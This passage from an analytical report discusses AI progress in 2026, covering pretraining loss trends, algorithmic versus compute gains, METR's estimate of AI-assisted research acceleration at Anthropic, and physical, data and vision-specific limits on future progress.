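Benchmark scores reflect the combined effects of several stages of training, while pretraining loss measures only the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is calculated from the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next in a text. It is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

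In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models on code they had not seen in training (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). The figures listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. These losses mean that the models gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47% respectively, as a geometric average. The small differences multiply over a passage, so for 100 tokens of code, a loss of 0.76 instead of 0.91 makes the correct text about three million times as probable.

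Loss is another basic measure that stayed nearly flat while models improved greatly. It hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model that had roughly the same loss but scored 149 for capability against GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning. On the scale of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the two models are 0.74 units apart, more than a year of progress at the average rate.

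The loss then began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. They found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Scaling laws would suggest the opposite. If effective compute grows at a steady rate, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly fall gets smaller. Suppose the loss is 0.90 and the floor is 0.50. A fall of 0.022 removes 5.5% of the 0.40 above the floor. If compute kept growing at the same rate, the yearly fall would be 0.021 one year later and 0.017 five years later. A fall of 0.156 in one year would remove 39% of the 0.40. That would require effective compute to double nearly nine times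 as often as before, or nearly eight times as often if the floor were zero.

The speed-up may be smaller than it looks. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the early line is too flat and the later one too steep. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, the loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, twice the earlier pace rather than seven times.

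Don't Worry About the Vase notes two weaknesses in the measurements. The test set is small, and OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so an uncorrected comparison would understate progress before 2026 and exaggerate the acceleration. That error could not produce the fall during 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

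### Algorithms, data and AI-assisted research

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, so gains need not stop when compute budgets stop growing. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has access to training budgets that outsiders have to estimate. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too high.

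The public data suggest a more even split between algorithms and compute. The leading models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gained about 0.55 units a year, of which about 0.30, or 54%, was at fixed compute. Overestimates of training compute could have lowered that share, but only if they were larger for newer models, since a constant error would not affect the trend. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test ideas.

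Some of the gains that such estimates attribute to better algorithms come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models on combinations of the methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer collections made training 12 times as efficient, newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient, and the two effects were mostly independent. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain in six years, or about 1.9 times a year, far below the sixfold estimate. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁹ operations and left out reinforcement learning. Patel and Han add that many new methods were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests with small models cannot measure.

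AI systems now do part of this research themselves, which could make the gains compound. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the effect. METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the capability scale had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

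A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

1. Capability grows through both training compute and better methods. If methods supply 54% of normal progress and compute keeps its old pace, methods have to improve (2 − 0.46) / 0.54 ≈ 2.9 times as fast for the total to double. Cotra's own range is 2.5 to 3, widened to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty about the role of AI.
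2. Finding methods takes researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of the work, so going 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, researchers may need to work about ten times as fast just to keep up the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to this estimate, though people are poor judges of their own productivity. The third step implies that progress can accelerate further if AI assistance keeps improving, but that it slows down again as ideas get harder to find if the assistance stays at tenfold.

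The evidence behind METR's conclusions is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

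A single jump can look like a faster trend. After Anthropic's strong results in early 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company might have caught up with its rivals or made an unusually large one-time increase in training compute. Claude Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so it may be a much larger model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the results of Anthropic's public models alone could reflect one jump followed by a return to the old pace. The scores of its unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

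### Reasons to expect a slower pace

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. When Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, the company credited more compute and organisational investment. But in November 2026, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

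Even so, the October report and METR's findings could both be right despite their differences. The companies may use AI differently, and METR's estimate of 1.4 times for all developers lies between their figures.

Writing code faster is also far from automating a whole laboratory. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the study of algorithmic progress on ImageNet, expects full automation of work to take much longer than many colleagues do. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Erdil gave a median date of 2040, and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a runaway cycle of AI improving AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. This forecast is compatible with rapid benchmark gains because it covers everything people do for a living.

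Physical limits may take effect sooner. Training compute for the largest systems grew tenfold a year between 2012 and 2019, and five more years at that rate would multiply it by 100,000. If the computation a dollar buys doubles every 1.5 years, as Stanford HAI estimates, it would grow about tenfold over those five years, and spending would still have to rise 10,000-fold. No company could pay for that or find enough electricity.

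Chips are already scarce. Supply agreements and AI orders take up about half of the available memory capacity, according to the market researcher IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). Plentiful electricity alone is not enough. China has abundant energy, but Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

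Data could run short too, but text is likely to do so before images. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues projected in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality text before 2026 and the stock of images between 2030 and 2060. Their 2024 revision focused on text and moved its date to between 2026 and 2032. The range for images is wide because it is uncertain how many pictures are online and how fast training sets will grow. Even with enough images overall, developers could still have too few of rare material, where the experiments with up to 100 billion image-text pairs found the largest gains.

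Developers can generate artificial data, but Patel and Han did not test how well it replaces real data. They warn that the main source of pretraining gains would stall if artificial data were a poor substitute, though they see no particular reason to expect this. In the experiments on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, imperfect generated images did raise the error floor.

### How much of this applies to vision

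The gains outside vision refute the idea that ImageNet's plateau marked a limit on machine learning in general, but they are weaker evidence about vision itself. OpenAI's loss figures come only from code, and the benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A single capability score can also hide poor vision. The paper cites an analysis in which two factors explained most of the variation between models. The first was general capability, and the second distinguished models that were strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics, a pattern common among Claude models.

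GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 but scored 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, where people scored 93.1%. Programs can check many mathematical answers and test code, so reinforcement learning has plenty of reliable feedback in math and coding. Such feedback is harder to get on whether a car would fit between two others in a photograph, unless somebody measures the gap or simulates the scene.

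Still, many of the causes of the wider gains also apply to vision. Multimodal models use the same language models, the same chips and increasingly the same AI-assisted research. Newer versions in most model families did better on the unpublished questions of Humanity's Sixth Sense, so some of the general improvement reaches visual tasks. AI has also begun to improve image classifiers directly, although Claude Fable 5's record on CIFAR-10 cut training time by only 7.6%. If research became twice as fast, progress in vision would probably speed up too, but by less than twofold as long as developers put most of their effort into code and mathematics.
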